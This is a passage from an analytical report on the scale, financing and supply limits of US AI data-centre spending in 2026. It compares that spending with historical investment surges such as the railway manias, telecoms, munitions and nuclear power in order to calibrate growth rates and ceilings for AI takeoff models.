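*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) also gives a figure of 2.5%, for the third quarter of 2026, but the match is a coincidence. Klein's figure comes from the US national accounts and covers spending by all businesses in the country on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings. It leaves out the hyperscalers' foreign data centres and includes purchases such as insurance companies' laptops. This spending averaged 1.3% of GDP from 2009 to 2024, so the increase that could be due to AI is about 1.2 percentage points of GDP.

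Epoch AI makes a similar subtraction to estimate the data centre share of GDP, using 2015–22 as the period for the earlier trend in computer spending. As a check, it compared the growth in computer spending with imports of AI chips and with Nvidia's sales to American customers, and found they moved closely together. The method would still undercount AI spending if companies had cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI.

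A rough calculation shows how much these adjustments narrow the gap between the company figures and the national accounts. It uses third-quarter spending at an annual rate and Epoch AI's assumption that about 70% of hyperscaler spending takes place in the United States.

| | $ billion a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies, worldwide | 955 | 3.0% |
| American part, at 70% | 670 | 2.1% |
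| American part above its 2022 level | 560 | 1.8% |
| National accounts, above the 2009–24 average | 380 | 1.2% |

Foreign and non-AI spending account for about two thirds of the original gap. Amazon's spending on robots and satellites accounts for part of the rest. Official statistics may also miss some AI equipment. Apricitas (2026) points out that they have trouble counting computer parts. Its figures show imports of computers and parts running at nearly $400 billion a year in late 2025, when recorded investment in computers was only about $270 billion. Some of those imports went to households or into warehouses, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

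Imports also complicate estimates of how much AI adds to economic growth. An imported server counts as investment, so it raises the investment share, but the national accounts subtract the import from GDP because it was produced abroad. Apricitas found that AI investment net of imports contributed only 0.3 percentage points to annualised American growth of 4.4%. That is the right figure for AI's effect on the economy that quarter, but a takeoff model needs gross spending, including spending on imported chips.

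Leases both raise and lower the company figures. Microsoft's reported capital spending includes finance leases, which work much like buying an asset on credit. Meta adds its repayments on such leases, and the other three companies report only cash purchases. Projects that somebody else owns may hardly appear. Fitzgerald describes data centres in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion. Meta is putting up 20% of that and will rent the finished buildings. Some Oracle customers pay in advance or bring their own chips, and Oracle's reported spending omits those arrangements. Wachter and Wachter also list smaller data centre owners, such as CoreWeave and xAI, whose $38 billion of spending in 2025 is not in the five-company total.

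Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6% of GDP is the projected cost of planned construction. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, and that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 later. That comes to $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032. The 3.6% is an average that includes future years, so it shouldn't be compared with a figure for 2026 as if both were measurements.

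Reaching $10.3 trillion would require spending to grow only about 13% a year from 2027 to 2032, if the whole five-company series counts towards that figure and spending is $1,090 billion in 2027. Excluding the foreign and non-AI parts of the series would raise the required rate.

### Money and computing power

Part of the growth in dollar spending comes from higher prices. By late 2025 computer memory cost more than three times as much as a year earlier, according to Apricitas, and computer prices in general were rising at close to their fastest pace on record. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft's $45.2 billion in the third quarter included higher memory and storage costs.

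Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) measures quantity rather than spending. It estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is an instantaneous rate of 92% a year.

That rate combines more chips with better chips. Davidson's 22% covers only chip output, so to compare the two, the improvement in computing per dollar has to come out of the 92%. What remains depends on how fast one thinks chips are improving:

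| Computing per dollar doubles every | Its growth, instantaneous | What remains, instantaneous | What remains, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 92% | 150% |
| 3 years | 23% | 69% | 98% |
| 2.5 years | 28% | 64% | 89% |
| 1.5 years | 46% | 45% | 57% |

The 2.5-year row uses the long-run trend in Cotra's forecast rather than this year's prices, to exclude the effect of the shortage. It gives spending growth of 64%, nearly three times Davidson's guess and well above the 40% that would have surprised Davidson. Davidson's guess would be right for AI chips only if computing per dollar had doubled every year.

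The five companies' spending grew at nearly the same rate, an instantaneous 63% from 2024 to 2026. The close agreement is partly luck, because capital spending also covers buildings and power, and the 2026 total is still a forecast.

Computing power has grown at a steady rate since 2024, while spending growth rose from 51% to 69% and then to somewhere between 80% and 110%. Some of the 2026 acceleration in spending therefore probably reflects higher prices, or payment for sites and equipment that will not run until later. A modeller who treats the 2026 growth in spending as growth in chips will overstate how much computing the money buys.

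Davidson's 22% is partly defensible because it was a guess about the world's total computing output. AI chips have been taking over factory capacity that used to make other chips, as Davidson had suspected before the surge began. Once AI chips fill most of the advanced production lines, growth will depend on building new ones.

The model also applies its 22% rate for more than a decade. Ten years at that rate multiplies spending by nine. The five companies will have multiplied theirs by 5.3 in the first three years, so growth of only 8% a year from 2026 to 2033 would bring the ten-year average down to 22%. The guess was far too low for the first years after wake-up, but it could still be about right as a ten-year average if the surge ends the way most earlier ones did.

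Capital spending offers no test of Davidson's guesses for research budgets, because companies mostly record researchers' pay as a running cost.

### Shortages of chips, memory and power

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Microsoft had just lowered its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In a table of forecasts, the cut looks like weaker demand rather than a supply delay.

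Other companies also describe strong demand for computing capacity. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet has been renting computing from other providers at higher cost because it can't build its own fast enough. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

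Executives have good reason to tell investors that demand is strong, but prices are harder to exaggerate. Oracle told analysts that every AI chip contract expiring between June and August was renewed or resold at 20% above the old price, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*. Most of those chips were at least four years old. In an ordinary market, chips of that age would rent for much less than when they were new, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. This is one company's account of one quarter, but a 20% increase is what we would expect in a real shortage.

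Klein traces the shortage to AI chips and memory, and finds that most of the extra spending goes to six suppliers: Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and TSMC. Companies further up the supply chain are now investing more in response. That should eventually relieve the shortage, though a chip factory takes two to five years to build, according to Davidson's sources.

**Electricity** may take as long. Van Nieuwerburgh considers reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as advances in chips. A 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity in a year as about 170,000 American homes, and needs its own substations and high-voltage connections. The gas pipeline meant to supply an Oracle data centre in New Mexico has fallen behind schedule, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 凤凰网科技, and Oracle was still applying for an air permit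 in September 2026. The company said the site remained on track.

These limits have slowed the buildout without stopping it. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of capacity to customers that quarter, almost three times as much as the quarter before.

### Cash, debt and leases

Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for this spending out of their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that in 2026 the five companies' capital spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

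Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together, it fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. Over twelve months, Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow in the quarter, and that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. A European fine and a build-up of chips for sale, as well as data centres, reduced Alphabet's free cash flow that quarter.

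Oracle has the least room. It owes $125 billion, and it has less cash and a lower credit rating than its larger rivals.

So the companies are borrowing, and the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That equals nearly 40% of the five companies' capital spending, although some of the money will refinance old debt or pay for other things. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

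The opacity comes largely from leases, joint ventures and separately financed companies that own the data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that these arrangements let pension funds, private lenders and others pay for buildings that a hyperscaler then rents for years. They increase the money available but don't remove the risk that demand will fall short. The debt may be much heavier on a single project than on the hyperscaler's own balance sheet. Microsoft's commitments for leases that hadn't yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

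Some of the revenue behind these investments comes from AI companies that are spending more than they earn. Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026). The promise helps Microsoft justify building capacity, but its value depends on Anthropic's ability to pay.

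Investors have begun to react to AI spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results and Amazon's fell about 7% after its own, while Microsoft's rose. The falls can't be attributed to AI spending alone, because Alphabet's search business had also grown more slowly than analysts expected and Amazon had missed its forecasts for revenue and earnings.

Even if investors turn against the spending, existing contracts will keep some of it going. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together these exceed five times its capital spending for 2026. They span many years and cover energy as well as equipment, so they don't fix any one year's budget. Still, British railway shareholders and telecom carriers also kept paying for a while after enthusiasm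 faded.

### Whether wake-up has already happened

The surge began in 2024 if the growth threshold is applied to total capital spending, but in 2023 at the latest if it is applied to AI chips. Total capital spending was flat in 2023 only because other cuts offset the growth in AI spending. Amazon's spending fell from $64 billion to $53 billion that year and Meta's from $31 billion to $28 billion, while the computing power of AI chips sold rose about sixfold. The first wave of finance also points to a 2023 start, as Microsoft made a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that year, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched.

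In Davidson's model, wake-up happens when AI reaches a certain level of capability, and the *Takeoff speeds update* put that in 2026. By the end of 2025, the five companies were already spending two and a half times as much as in 2023. Evidently, either companies didn't wait for AI to reach that level, or AI reached it sooner than the update assumed.

The shortages are better evidence of wake-up than any of these dates. Davidson expected supply to start limiting growth at wake-up, and by 2026 several of the largest buyers wanted more computing than they could get. By that test, wake-up has happened, at least for the American technology companies and their lenders.

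Apricitas, whose data run to late 2025, calls the boom "an almost uniquely American phenomenon". Business investment in computers was still below its 2022 high in Britain and Canada and showed no rapid acceleration in Japan or the European Union. China's investment in software and information technology was up about 20% in a year, but from a much lower level. Governments have hardly begun to spend on the scale of the five companies. Spending could therefore accelerate again if other countries or governments join in, much as the commitment to reach the Moon prolonged the growth that had started after Sputnik.

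The growth rate of AI spending rose in each of the three years after 2023, and forecasters expect it to fall in the fourth, whereas takeoff models assume a single step from slow to fast growth. The main risk in running such a model from 2026 is counting wake-up twice, because current growth rates already include it and the model may add another jump when its AI reaches the threshold.

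## Choosing which precedents AI resembles

AI spending has grown faster than spending on telecoms or American railroads did, and more slowly than spending on British railways or American munitions. The table brings together the record sheets for all the cases:

| Case | Class | Base, share of GDP | Peak growth | Sustained growth | Duration (years) | Peak share | Fall after peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
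| British railways, 1830s | Private boom | 0.07% | 106% | 88% | 7 | 2.0% | 51% |
| British railways, 1840s | Private boom | 1.0% | 162% | 106% | 2 | 7.3% | 70% |
| American railroads, to 1873 | Private boom | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5–6% | 65% |
| American railroads, 1880s | Private boom | 1% | 126% | 47% | 1–4 | 4% | 55% |
| Telecoms, from 1996 | Private boom | 0.6% | 29% | 22% | 4 | 1.2% | 52% |
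| Electrification, from 1916 | Slow adoption | 0.3–0.4% | 103% | 43% | 8 | 0.9% | 15% |
| Manhattan Project | Crash programme | 0.01% | Over 1,000% | 294% | 2 | 0.4% | 66% |
| NASA | Crash programme | 0.1% | 101% | 92% | 5 | 0.7% | 13% |
| American munitions | War | 0.3% | 344% | 194% | 4 | 19% | Most of it |
| British, Soviet and German munitions | War | Already large | 59–86% | 41–46% | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
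| AI, five companies | – | 0.5% | 80–110% | 74% | 2 so far | 2.5% so far | None yet |

Among the precedents, peak growth ranges from 29% to over 1,000%, and sustained growth from 22% to at least 294%. The surges lasted from one to eight years, or up to 40 if electrification is counted from the 1880s.

A forecaster who has chosen a class of precedents still knows little about the growth rate. There are eleven sustained growth rates, counting Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany separately, and about 64% of the variance in their instantaneous rates lies within classes. Without the Manhattan Project, that share rises above 90%. Eleven cases are too few to settle the matter.

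Starting size separates the growth rates better. All three cases that started at 0.1% of GDP or less grew by at least 88% a year. The other eight grew at a median of about 45% a year, and AI has grown faster than six of them.

The choice of class matters more for the peak share, which was below 1% for the crash programmes, 1.2% to 7.3% for the private booms and 19% for American munitions. It also matters for duration, but mainly because electrification took much longer than everything else.

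### Six tests of resemblance

Since growth rates can't identify which precedents AI resembles, the comparison has to rest on what drove the spending and what limited it. Six features matter most: who pays and why, the size of the spending base, whether demand or supply limits growth, how long the assets last, whether rivals are racing, and whether the product can speed up its own production.

Private companies pay for most AI investment and expect a profit, as railway and telecom companies did. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for the hyperscalers' extra computing from 2025 to 2028. Suppliers also help with financing. Lightsource (2026), a procurement software company, cites a Reuters report that Nvidia would support OpenAI's lease on an Ohio campus with up to $105 billion of credit. Lucent and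 Nortel took a similar risk when they lent to telecom companies.

Some government funding would not put AI in a different class of precedents. The transcontinental railroad also depended on government support, as Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* noted when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, floated a federal guarantee for AI infrastructure.

AI spending was already 0.5% of GDP in 2023, far above the starting levels of the Manhattan Project and NASA, so neither is a good source for a growth rate. A forecast that begins in 2026 starts from 2.5%, and few surges have grown quickly from that level. British railways did, passing 2.5% in 1846 and reaching 7.3% a year later. So did American munitions, which passed 2.5% in 1941 and reached 19% in 1944. Investment in American railroads before the Civil War peaked very close to that level, rising from 0.2% of GDP in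 1830 to 0.9% in 1839 and 2.6% in 1854, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). It also climbed much more slowly than any private boom in the table.

In late 2026, supply limits AI spending more than demand does, and in this respect AI is most like war production. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a data centre one year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the life of the site. An owner should therefore be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year sooner. But paying more doesn't save much time when suppliers have little left to sell. According to Lightsource, GE Vernova has almost sold out of gas turbines through 2029, and the largest transformers take up to five years to arrive.

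Skilled labour is scarce as well. American construction is short of about 500,000 workers, and electricians are the hardest to find. British railway companies could find workers more easily because much of their work was unskilled. An average of 172,000 men a year built railways from 1845 to 1849, nearly three times the average for 1831 to 1870, according to *Railways* by the history blogger richardjohnbr (2008).

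Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway track. Kedrosky, quoted by Willison, therefore objects to the railway comparison: "These are not railroads—we aren't building century-long infrastructure." Wachter and Wachter accept the point about chips. They assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value a year, so companies replace most of today's hardware within four years. In their view, what matters is whether the productivity gain justifies the investment when companies make it. They add that Americans eventually abandoned about 63% of their railroad mileage, but only decades after the boom, once cars and highways had taken the traffic.

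Short asset lives also affect how far spending can fall after a peak. American railroads cut their spending by two thirds in the early 1870s while their stock of track and equipment kept growing. With 25% depreciation, and assuming a steady stock in 2022, the five companies' capital would be worth about $1.5 trillion at the end of 2026. Replacing a quarter of it each year would cost about $370 billion, or 46% of their 2026 spending. They could cut spending by about half before their stock began to shrink, though cheaper chips would let them cut further without losing computing power. This need for replacement makes a 70% fall, like that of British railways, less likely unless customers no longer want the computing, in which case companies can let the chips wear out.

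Rivals are racing to build AI, but requiring a precedent to have similar competition rules out few of them. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research by Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) on how competition for future profits can produce exceptionally large investment under uncertainty. Such competition also drove investment in the 1840s, when two giant British railways fought over the width of the track. Odlyzko thinks each would have been better off losing. Telecom carriers raced too, as did the governments behind the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. Electrification is the exception, since many American utilities had a local monopoly by the time their spending peaked.

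AI could speed up its own production more than any of the precedents could. Railways carried iron for building more railways, but they couldn't design locomotives. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describes a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, attracting investment and speeding up hardware research, which leads to better AI. If that loop becomes strong, growth forecasts based on any of the precedents will be too low. AI can already help design chips and write software, but it can't yet cast turbine blades or wire substations, and both are among the inputs in short supply.

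### The case for a private infrastructure boom

By these tests, AI resembles a private infrastructure boom more than anything else. Wachter and Wachter call the American railroad era the closest historical analogue. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that AI, like railroads, electrification and telecoms, requires a large physical network and heavy financing, and that its returns depend on uncertain future demand. Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, says private investment in new infrastructure last reached a comparable scale with the railroads of the 1870s.

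The World Bank (2026) also sees a similarity in investors' beliefs. It compares a 2018 finding that demand for AI computing doubled every 3.4 months with the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 2018 figure described computing used in the largest training runs, which had grown that fast, while the traffic claim was false for most of the telecom boom. Either figure could still mislead someone who used it to forecast total demand.

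Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, made the main objection at a conference in Berkeley in August 2026. According to Lightsource, Sekhon called AI "the biggest scientific bet our civilization has ever made" and did not count the railways as a scientific bet, because engineers already knew how to build them and only the business case was in doubt. AI companies are paying for systems whose abilities nobody can be sure of in advance.

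Sekhon is right about the 1840s but not about the 1830s. Odlyzko describes the railways of the mid-1830s as an untested and rapidly changing technology, and says it was unclear whether engineers could build the planned lines or whether passengers would use them. Spending still grew almost as fast as in the 1840s, so scientific uncertainty doesn't seem to have slowed investors much.

But it could change how the surge ends. Sekhon expects companies to keep spending as long as more computing keeps producing better AI, but acknowledges that current revenue doesn't cover the cost. AI spending could therefore collapse either because customers don't pay enough or because technical progress stalls. Only the first was a serious danger to railway companies in the 1840s.

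Investment can continue after a boom ends. According to richardjohnbr, British railways raised more than 60% of their capital for the period 1825 to 1875 after 1850, when the Railway Mania was over. A forecaster who uses this class should allow for another surge.

### The case for a crash programme or a war economy

Sekhon's description of AI as a scientific bet is also the best argument for comparing it with the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which show how much a government will pay for a technology that may not work. Cotra and Epoch AI both used these programmes to set a budget, and Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of AI as it had of the atomic bomb.

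Size is the main problem with this class. AI spending is more than three times as large a share of GDP as NASA's was at its peak. Lightsource calculates that about every five months, the hyperscalers spend as much as the whole Apollo programme cost, adjusted for inflation. The Manhattan Project could grow so fast because it took steel and workers from a much larger war economy. AI companies already buy most of the advanced AI chips, so they can't take them from a larger user.

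Supporters can reply that a government that saw AI as a military necessity would accept spending a much higher share of GDP on it than it did on the Moon program. That may be true, but it is an argument for using the war economy as the precedent.

Davidson argued in the *Takeoff speeds report* that wartime munitions production was a suitable precedent because buyers would want more chips than anyone could make. By 2026, demand had largely outgrown supply. The usual objection is that a chip company in peacetime lacks the convertible car factories, idle workforce and rationing that helped munitions makers.

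High prices partly ration scarce resources. Marciniak points out that grid capacity, engineers and finance committed to data centres are not available for housing, manufacturing or heating. Sekhon marvelled at how the whole planet could "reorient to a new target". Lightsource answers that it is doing so at the pace of forging shops and transformer plants. High prices also increase spending without adding output, and RBC, a Canadian bank, estimates that higher memory prices account for about a third of the growth in the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026.

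Within this class, Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany are better guides than the United States because their arms industries, like the chip industry, were already large when they had to expand.

### The case for slow adoption

*AI and the Economy* (2026) compares AI with electricity, which brought its greatest benefits by raising productivity in other industries. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, also cite the electric dynamo as evidence that gains can arrive late, because companies first have to reorganise. They call the analogy between AI and past technology booms "useful but dangerous", since AI has a different supply chain and earns money differently.

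The obvious objection to using electrification as a precedent is that AI spending has grown much faster. It rose from 0.5% of GDP to 2.5% in three years, while spending by American utilities took four decades to reach 0.9%, so electrification has already failed as a model of how fast companies build.

It may still be a good model of how fast customers change. If most businesses need ten years to reorganise around AI, the revenue will arrive long after the data centre bills. Odlyzko found this pattern in both the Railway Mania and the internet boom. People adopted the new services more slowly than investors expected, and the investors lost their money. Slow adoption would then shorten the surge rather than slow its start.

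### The case for using AI's own record

Some forecasters don't use precedents. Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth of AI computing clusters, and the *Takeoff speeds update* replaced several of Davidson's guesses with measured trends. If AI is unprecedented, as Sekhon says, only its own record is relevant.

Extending the previous year's growth rate has worked well over short periods. In January 2026 analysts expected the five companies to spend about $485 billion that year, according to Reuters figures in Lightsource. By July they expected $730 billion. Repeating the previous year's 69% growth would have given $644 billion, which is also below the July estimate but much closer to it.

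Extrapolating from recent growth doesn't work over longer periods. At 74% a year, with the economy growing 5%, AI spending would reach 19% of American GDP in 2030, the same share as munitions in 1944. Something has to stop the growth before then, and three years of data aren't enough to tell what will stop it or when. Forecasts differ as a result. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, cited forecasts that imply growth of more than 60% in 2027. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or 16% a year.

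Defenders can fairly say that nobody has to extend a trend for five years. But they should be careful about calling AI unprecedented, because estimates of AI spending differ. Tunguz put AI infrastructure spending at 1.6% of GDP in 2024, twice the share in the five-company series for that year.

### Surges that are missing from the list

The table includes these cases because people found the spending remarkable. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) describes a British mania of the mid-1820s that few lists include. Investors put about £43 million, slightly over 10% of a year's GDP, into companies (most prominently Latin American mines) and foreign loans, and the public later regarded nearly all of it as lost.

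Successful booms can be forgotten too. The investor Jeremy Grantham claimed in 2001 that all 28 manias in one study had ended with prices back at their old trend. Odlyzko's counterexample is the British railway boom of the 1830s, which made money for its investors. If people mostly remember the booms that ruined investors, the falls in the table are probably larger than those of a typical surge.

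Growth in AI spending can look fast or ordinary depending on the precedent chosen. According to the investment firm Apollo's *Macroeconomic Indicators & Trends*, data-centre spending is rising by 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year, faster than American housing or telecoms spending did in their booms. But British railway spending rose faster still, by 2.1 points a year from 1844 to 1847.

A more serious gap is the lack of technologies that people recognised as important but stopped buying, such as nuclear power. In the early 1970s, official forecasts put American nuclear capacity in 2000 at roughly 1,000 gigawatts. Reaching that from about 37 gigawatts in 1975 required growth of 14% a year. Capacity actually grew by 4% a year, to about 98 gigawatts. Utilities cancelled about half of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than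 expected. Even the 4% overstates new investment, because much of the added capacity came from reactors that utilities had ordered before 1975.

Adding such cases lowers the average sustained growth rate. The table treats each stalled technology as growing 4% a year and averages the instantaneous rates before converting back:

| Cases included | Average per year | Median per year |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven surges | 80% | 47% |
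| With nuclear power | 72% | 47% |
| With four stalled technologies | 56% | 43% |
| With eleven stalled technologies | 37% | 13% |

Including one stalled case barely changes a forecast based on the median, but including eleven would change it completely. Nobody has counted how many stalled cases there are. Federal energy research, which never passed 0.1% of GDP, may be another.

AI's surge has already begun, so a forecaster no longer has to ask whether recognition leads to one. Nuclear power remains a relevant precedent because its surge, a boom in reactor orders that began in the mid-1960s, stalled while official forecasts still expected decades of growth. Extrapolating the trend in 1974 would have missed that stall, and doing the same for AI in 2026 could miss one too.

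### Which class to weight

The right weights depend on what the forecaster thinks will limit AI spending:

| Main limit on AI spending | Class to weight most | What to take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and skilled workers | War production outside the United States | Growth rate |
| The patience of investors and lenders | Railways and telecoms | Duration and the fall after the peak |
| How quickly customers can use AI | Electrification | The delay before revenue arrives |
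| A government's willingness to pay | NASA and the Manhattan Project | What happens once the goal is reached |
| Nothing yet | AI since 2023 | Growth over the next year or two |

A forecaster who isn't sure which limit applies can average the classes. If several limits apply at once, averaging gives too high a forecast, because spending can't grow faster than the tightest limit allows. In that case, making a separate forecast for each limit and using the lowest one in each year works better.

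Supply will probably be the tightest limit on AI spending in 2027, because turbines are sold out and memory is scarce. After that, finance looks more likely to be the main limit, because hyperscalers' capital spending has caught up with their operating cash flow. This suggests using war production as the precedent for the next year or so, and private booms to estimate how long the surge will last. If waits for turbines and transformers shorten, or lenders demand higher interest from data-centre owners, there would be reason to shift weight to private booms sooner.

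## Setting a growth rate, a duration and a ceiling

Once a forecaster has decided how much weight each class of precedents deserves, four steps turn the historical record into model inputs:

1. Take a range of sustained growth rates from each class, not one peak year, and combine the ranges using the weights.
2. Choose a ceiling as a share of GDP.
3. Calculate how long spending would take to reach the ceiling at those rates.
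4. Compare the answer with how long past surges lasted. If it is longer than nearly all of them, at least one input has to change.

Growth rates below are instantaneous unless "a year" follows them.

### Checking that the three numbers agree

The third step uses the formula

T = ln(ceiling share / present share) / (g − GDP growth),

where T is the number of years of fast growth left and g is the growth rate of spending. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter put the five hyperscalers' spending for the year at 2.4% of American GDP, and their figures imply growth of 54% from 2023 to 2026. Suppose the ceiling is 10% of American GDP and the economy grows at 3%. The natural logarithm of 10/2.4 is 1.43. At Davidson's 22%, spending reaches the ceiling in 1.43/0.19 = 7.5 years. At 54%, it takes 1.43/0.51 = 2.8 years. The October forecasts, which raise the share to 2.5% and the growth rate to 56%, shorten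 both results by two to three months.

The ceiling matters about as much as the growth rate:

| Ceiling, share of US GDP | Nearest precedent | Years at 22% | Years at 30% | Years at 54% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | American railroads | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 7.3% | British railways, 1847 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10% | None | 7.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| 19% | American munitions, 1944 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 4.1 |

A ceiling has to be a share of GDP for a single year. Odlyzko puts the capital invested in the British railway manias of the 1840s and 1860s at 15–20% of GDP, but each of those figures covers a whole mania. Using one as a ceiling would set it at more than twice the railways' peak annual share.

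GDP growth should include inflation because the spending figures do. Wachter and Wachter assume 3% with inflation included, which is low. At 5%, spending would take 8.4 years to reach the ceiling instead of 7.5. The formula fails if AI speeds up the economy enough. Davidson expects AI that can do nearly all cognitive work to raise the growth of world output to at least 30% a year, or 26% as an instantaneous rate. Spending that grew at 22% would then shrink as a share of the economy and never reach the ceiling. A simulation avoids this problem if it recalculates the share every year.

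AI's surge had lasted two years by 2026, and the companies expect to spend more in 2027, so the relevant precedents are those that kept growing for more than two years. Five clearly did: British railways in the 1830s, telecoms, electrification from 1916, NASA and American munitions. Their surges lasted between four and eight years, with a median of five. The median would put the peak of AI spending in 2029, and the range would put it between 2028 and 2032.

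Growth of 22% up to a ceiling of 10% fails this check because spending would not peak until 2034, after about ten years. Either number could be right, but using both means assuming that AI's surge will last longer than any of the five past surges.

Run backwards, the formula shows that three more years of growth would take spending to 4.2% of GDP at a growth rate of 22%, 5.4% at 30% and 11.1% at 54%. No private boom in the record reached 11%, so growth of 54% would probably have to stop before three years had passed. At that rate, spending would pass the British railway peak in a little over two years.

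### Weighting the growth rates

The simplest way to combine classes is to give each one a range and treat every rate within it as equally likely. Three classes are enough for an example:

- War production, 20–38%. The bottom is Davidson's reduced figure for chips, and the top is the fastest three-year growth in British munitions.
- Private booms, 20–72%, from American telecoms to British railways in the 1840s.
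- Slow adoption, 10–36%. American electric utilities averaged the lower rate from 1904 to 1924 and the higher one in their three fastest years.

The calculation excludes the crash programmes because they started from almost nothing. The chance that growth is below a given rate is the weighted average of the chances in the three classes. With equal weights, for example, the chance that growth is below 38% is (1 + 18/52 + 1)/3, or 78%.

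| Weights: war, booms, slow adoption | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Years from 2.4% to 10% of GDP at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18% | 30% | 56% | 5.3 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 21% | 31% | 55% | 5.1 |
| 20, 70, 10 | 22% | 36% | 65% | 4.3 |
| 20, 20, 60 | 14% | 27% | 46% | 5.9 |
| Lowest of the three | 13% | 21% | 29% | 7.7 |

The median moves by only nine points across the first four rows because the three ranges overlap between 20% and 36%, but the tails move more. Someone who needs only a central estimate can choose the weights quickly. Someone planning for very fast growth should think carefully about how much weight to give private booms, since only that class contains rates above 38%.

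The last row is for a forecaster who thinks supply, finance and customers all limit spending at once. Its growth rate is the lowest of a set of independent draws, one from each class. This lowers the median by nine points compared with equal weights, a drop as large as the whole spread among the other rows. The result is close to Davidson's 22%, though Davidson derived that figure differently.

AI spending's 54% growth rate is near the 90th percentile when past surges are weighted equally. Growth that fast could continue, but it would be unusual. The sustained rates come from each surge's three fastest years, and AI may already have had its three fastest, which is a reason to lean towards the lower half of the range.

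One set of inputs that passes the check is growth of 30%, or 35% a year, for three more years, up to about 5.4% of American GDP. Spending would then be roughly $1.0 trillion in 2027 and $1.9 trillion in 2029. The 2027 figure is slightly below Wachter and Wachter's $1.09 trillion. It is also about 3% of GDP, and according to Slok, most forecasters expect spending to stay at that level until 2029. The forecast based on precedents is therefore very close to the consensus for 2027, but it has growth continuing for two years after that.

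### Why progress lags behind spending

More spending buys more chips fairly quickly but takes much longer to produce better ones. In the Full Takeoff Model, computing per dollar depends on cumulative R&D, the industry's total R&D spending to date. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates the relationship by dividing the growth rate of computing per dollar by that of cumulative R&D. From 2006 to 2022, computing per dollar for graphics chips grew 28% a year while cumulative R&D grew 5.4%, so each doubling of cumulative R&D went with about 5.2 doublings of computing per dollar. Other periods give ratios between 4.3 and 7.1. The model lowers the ratio as chips approach physical limits.

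If yearly R&D spending starts growing at 17% after wake-up, cumulative R&D grows at only about 4% at first, because the new spending is small compared with the total from earlier decades. If cumulative R&D also grew at 17%, computing per dollar would grow at 5.2 × 17% = 88% a year and double about every nine months. Davidson estimates that computing per dollar takes more than ten years to reach this pace.

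Davidson worried that this was too conservative, because a one-time jump in R&D spending, which the model leaves out, would shorten the lag. The table works through both cases, keeping the ratio at 5.2 and using a doubling of yearly R&D as the jump:

| Years after wake-up | Growth of cumulative R&D | Growth of computing per dollar | Same, if R&D first doubles at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 21% | 42% |
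| 5 | 7% | 37% | 60% |
| 10 | 11% | 55% | 73% |
| 20 | 15% | 80% | 85% |

With the jump, chips improve as fast after four years as they would after ten without it. The real lag could be longer than the table suggests, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

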